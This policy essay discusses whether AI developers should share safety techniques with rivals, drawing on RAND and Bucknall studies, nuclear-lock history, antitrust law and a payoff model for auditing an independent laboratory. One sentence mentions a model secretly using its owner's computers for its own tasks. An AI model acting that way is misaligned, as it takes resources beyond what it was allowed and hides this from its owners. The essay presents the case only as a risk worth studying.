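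RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) notes that American officials hesitated to give Pakistan better locks for its nuclear weapons because Pakistan might then have felt safe enough to keep the weapons closer to readiness. Likewise, an army might put a more controllable AI system in charge of something important before the system was reliable enough.

The holder may also want to keep a safety technique for commercial reasons. That would make its threat to withhold it more believable, but wouldn't reduce the danger if the laboratory refuses.

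### Which safety techniques also raise capability?

A good example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. They use it to stop models from giving harmful answers, but it also made chatbots much more useful and easier to sell. RAND adds that a developer could use it to make a model follow Chinese Communist Party ideology.

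Other techniques improve capabilities less directly. A test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks can also be used to train a model to carry them out. Interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally, has inspired more efficient designs in a few cases. Such designs would especially help Chinese developers, who have trouble getting the best chips.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, look for work that rivals could share at less risk. They ask whether cooperation would advance AI capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets or give someone a chance to do harm.

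| Area | Example | A danger of working together |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a company used for training | Inspectors learn about a data centre's security, or a partner hides a back door in the checking tool |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A country steers the standard to favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing centre for safety research | A partner uses it to build harmful systems |
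| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks | Methods that draw out a model's best performance also make it more capable |

Bucknall and colleagues consider verification and protocols the easier areas for cooperation, but they don't rule out the other two. They assess the risks and leave the benefits of each area for later work.

Withholding verification methods would be especially unwise for a holder that wants to bargain. The holder can't enforce its terms without inspections, and an outsider won't trust an inspection tool it hasn't been able to examine. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people to find flaws, which would make a back door harder to hide.

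RAND goes further and suggests that the United States might avoid technical cooperation with China altogether. The two countries could instead discuss how to manage risks and report incidents. The United States could learn from China here, since all three Chinese AI regulations in force when RAND wrote required some form of incident reporting. Discussing these topics is relatively safe because it reveals little about how to build a powerful system, but for the same reason neither country would accept much inspection in exchange for the information.

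RAND argues that a lead of even a few months over Chinese developers could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up, though it accepts that skilled Chinese researchers will, to some extent, find American techniques anyway. The lead would matter most for techniques that greatly increase capability. Withholding a technique that mainly prevents accidents would leave the rival's systems needlessly dangerous for those months.

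### Why do laboratories leave safety research unpublished?

AI companies already keep some of their safety research to themselves. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying publication of "strategic" papers about generative AI by six months, though the policy was not aimed at safety research in particular. But much safety work probably goes unpublished simply because it makes a small advance and writing it up would take researchers away from other projects.

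AI safety researchers disagree about how much commercial motives matter. A company may want to keep a technique secret if it makes its models more reliable, because business customers will pay for reliability. Makers of self-driving cars have been reluctant to share crash data for a similar reason. But customers have little reason to pay for a technique that only prevents a global catastrophe, because everyone else would benefit too. This suggests companies have less commercial reason to hide work on the most serious risks.

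One difficulty is that the same technique may serve both commercial and safety purposes. For example, a model that secretly uses its owner's computers for its own tasks costs the owner money, and its behaviour may also be an early sign of something much worse. Methods for supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check also help make it more capable, so a company may have both a commercial and a safety reason to withhold them.

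This secrecy comes with no offer, and other laboratories may build stronger models without the research. Some researchers have suggested that a trusted intermediary could decide which details are safe to pass on. The intermediary would have to understand the work well enough to spot a hidden capability gain, which even the work's inventors may miss.

### What do nuclear locks teach about sharing with a rival?

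In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. It did not demand restraint in return, because Americans were also safer if nobody could set off a Soviet weapon by accident or without orders.

Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, compares this case with later American decisions about sharing nuclear safety and security technology with China, Pakistan and Russia. The early locks were easy to share because American officials could explain them without revealing how their weapons worked. More complex technology requires tacit knowledge, and Ding concludes that sharing it depends on trust between the two sides' scientists. American and Russian weapons scientists built such trust after the Cold War while working together to secure Russian nuclear material.

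Looking at the same history, RAND thinks that earlier contact between experts also helped sharing with the Soviet Union succeed, and that a lack of contact hindered it with China and Pakistan even though circumstances tended to favour sharing. Four cases are too few to show how much each cause mattered. The Soviet Union, for example, received a simple device and already had some contact with American experts, so either could explain the success.

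Contact can also end for reasons unrelated to the technology. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that China came late to nuclear science, power and safety and was eager to learn. The United States and China opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. Official cooperation has since broken down because of their rivalry, according to NTI (2026). In July 2026, NTI helped bring American and Chinese experts to the centre for unofficial talks.

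Some AI techniques are easy to pass on. Bucknall and colleagues mention that simply telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks. A holder can share such a technique in an email, without much contact, but a thief can also take it easily and a rival may soon think of it. A complicated training process may depend on hundreds of small judgements about data, settings and when to start again. To learn it, the outsider's engineers might have to spend months working beside the holder's, and they would see much else in that time.

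The techniques that give a holder the most leverage may therefore be the hardest to share with a rival it distrusts. Scientists may also need years to build trust, while a lead in AI may last only months, so RAND recommends starting contact early, before either country has a particular technique to share.

### What can competing laboratories lawfully agree?

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced a voluntary agreement under which members share safety information. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that few details of how this works are public. Companies can also cooperate directly. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, though only on models already public.

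If an accident at one company would harm the rest, a warning about a dangerous flaw helps every member, including the one that gives it. Members have less reason to share a method that would help a competitor. The Forum could in principle offer such methods only to laboratories that accept stricter rules, which would make it a research club like those in the climate models. American antitrust law would then become a larger obstacle.

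Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts normally condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output without considering their benefits. They judge most other agreements by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They would probably judge a joint safety test in this more lenient way, but an agreement to delay new models looks like a limit on output.

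Felstead examines four ways companies might pause when a model turns out to have dangerous abilities. A company that pauses on its own runs little legal risk because it has made no agreement. A contract in which competitors promise to pause together carries considerable risk. If each company instead signs a separate contract with the same auditor that requires it to pause when a competitor's model fails a test, a court may still see a joint limit on output. Independent auditors and objective tests would at least help the companies argue for more lenient treatment. Obeying a law that requires a pause does not violate antitrust law.

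Trading know-how for restraint is risky for the same reason. A laboratory that promises a competitor to build fewer or weaker models in exchange for a training method has agreed to limit output, even if its purpose is good. Federal authorities, state governments and private parties can all sue, so a friendly administration can't remove the risk by itself. Even companies with a sound legal case may avoid cooperating if they fear an investigation. Felstead therefore recommends new legislation or official guidance on what AI companies may do together.

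The risk also depends on what companies tell each other. They can report that an attack gets past a model's safeguards without revealing prices or release dates. But reports on a laboratory's training plans could help a competitor decide when to release its own model, so a scheme that checks compliance should keep those reports from the competitor.

### How might an offer to an independent laboratory work?

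Suppose a leading AI company has found a cheaper way to train models to reason, along with several related techniques. An independent laboratory in the same country would need about nine months to find the main method on its own. The company wants the laboratory to test its models for dangerous abilities before release, report serious incidents and admit an auditor. It does not ask the laboratory to slow its research, which would be a much greater sacrifice and would create the antitrust problem.

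The holder first gives away safety techniques that add little capability, along with its tests and incident reports. This makes the outside laboratory's systems safer even if the talks fail, and the two companies' engineers get used to working together.

The holder next has to prove that the training method is worth having. If the holder explains the method before the laboratory signs, the laboratory no longer needs to accept the terms. The laboratory could instead choose a set of problems and let the holder train a small model to solve them, while the auditor confirms how much computing power that took. After signing, the laboratory receives one technique each quarter, starting with those that a document can explain, followed by those that need visiting engineers.

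Both companies choose the auditor, and neither can dismiss it alone. The laboratory states which tests it ran and how much computing power it used, and the auditor checks this against the laboratory's records. Bucknall and colleagues point out that confirming a claim reveals less than searching a system for unknown facts. The auditor tells the holder only whether the laboratory has complied, so the holder doesn't learn its competitor's plans. The laboratory could still rent computers without the auditor's knowledge, so the auditor also needs access to the laboratory's spending records and staff.

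A late report should lead to a warning and a deadline. If the laboratory hides a test result, the holder stops supplying techniques. This penalizes the laboratory only while it expects to learn more from the holder.

Suppose that each quarter's technique is worth $5 million to the laboratory and that complying costs it $2 million. The laboratory gets the technique at the start of the quarter and then decides whether to comply. If it cheats, it saves $2 million, but the auditor has a 50 percent chance of catching it and ending the supply. If the laboratory expects *N* more quarters of techniques, cheating costs it on average

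0.5 × (5 − 2) × *N* = 1.5*N* million dollars.

The laboratory should comply if *N* is above about 1.3. Once the holder has almost run out of techniques, the laboratory does better by cheating. The holder can prevent this by requiring a deposit that the laboratory loses if the auditor catches it cheating. Even with nothing more to learn, a laboratory that has deposited $5 million would lose $2.5 million on average by cheating, which is more than the $2 million it would save.

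Restraint is much harder to secure this way. Suppose the laboratory had promised not to train a certain kind of model, then got a single chance to gain $40 million by secretly training one. Without a deposit, it would refuse only if it expected to receive techniques for about 27 more quarters, or almost seven years. If it expected no more techniques, the deposit would have to exceed $80 million to deter it. A small laboratory might be unable to raise that much, and a large one might have even more to gain from cheating.

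The laboratory also needs protection against losing its supply. The contract can list the only grounds for cutting it off and let the laboratory continue its own research. Dennis and colleagues warn that a ban on developing competing models could prevent a recipient from ever becoming independent.

The holder could also give written instructions and code for the promised techniques to an independent agent. The agent would release them on schedule unless the auditor reported a breach, so the holder could not withhold them to demand new terms. This works only for techniques that already exist and can be written down, which excludes engineers' skill and future discoveries. Thieves would also have good reason to attack the agent's computers.

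For the rest, the holder could post a bond that pays the laboratory if the supply stops without a breach. If rebuilding the laboratory's own research team would cost $15 million, the bond should cover at least that much. It could also pay out if a government forbids further sharing, since the laboratory would lose just as much, but the holder would then be insuring against a decision outside its control. After the American government's order of June 2026 cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models, a holder would probably charge a foreign laboratory more for that insurance, or refuse to provide it.
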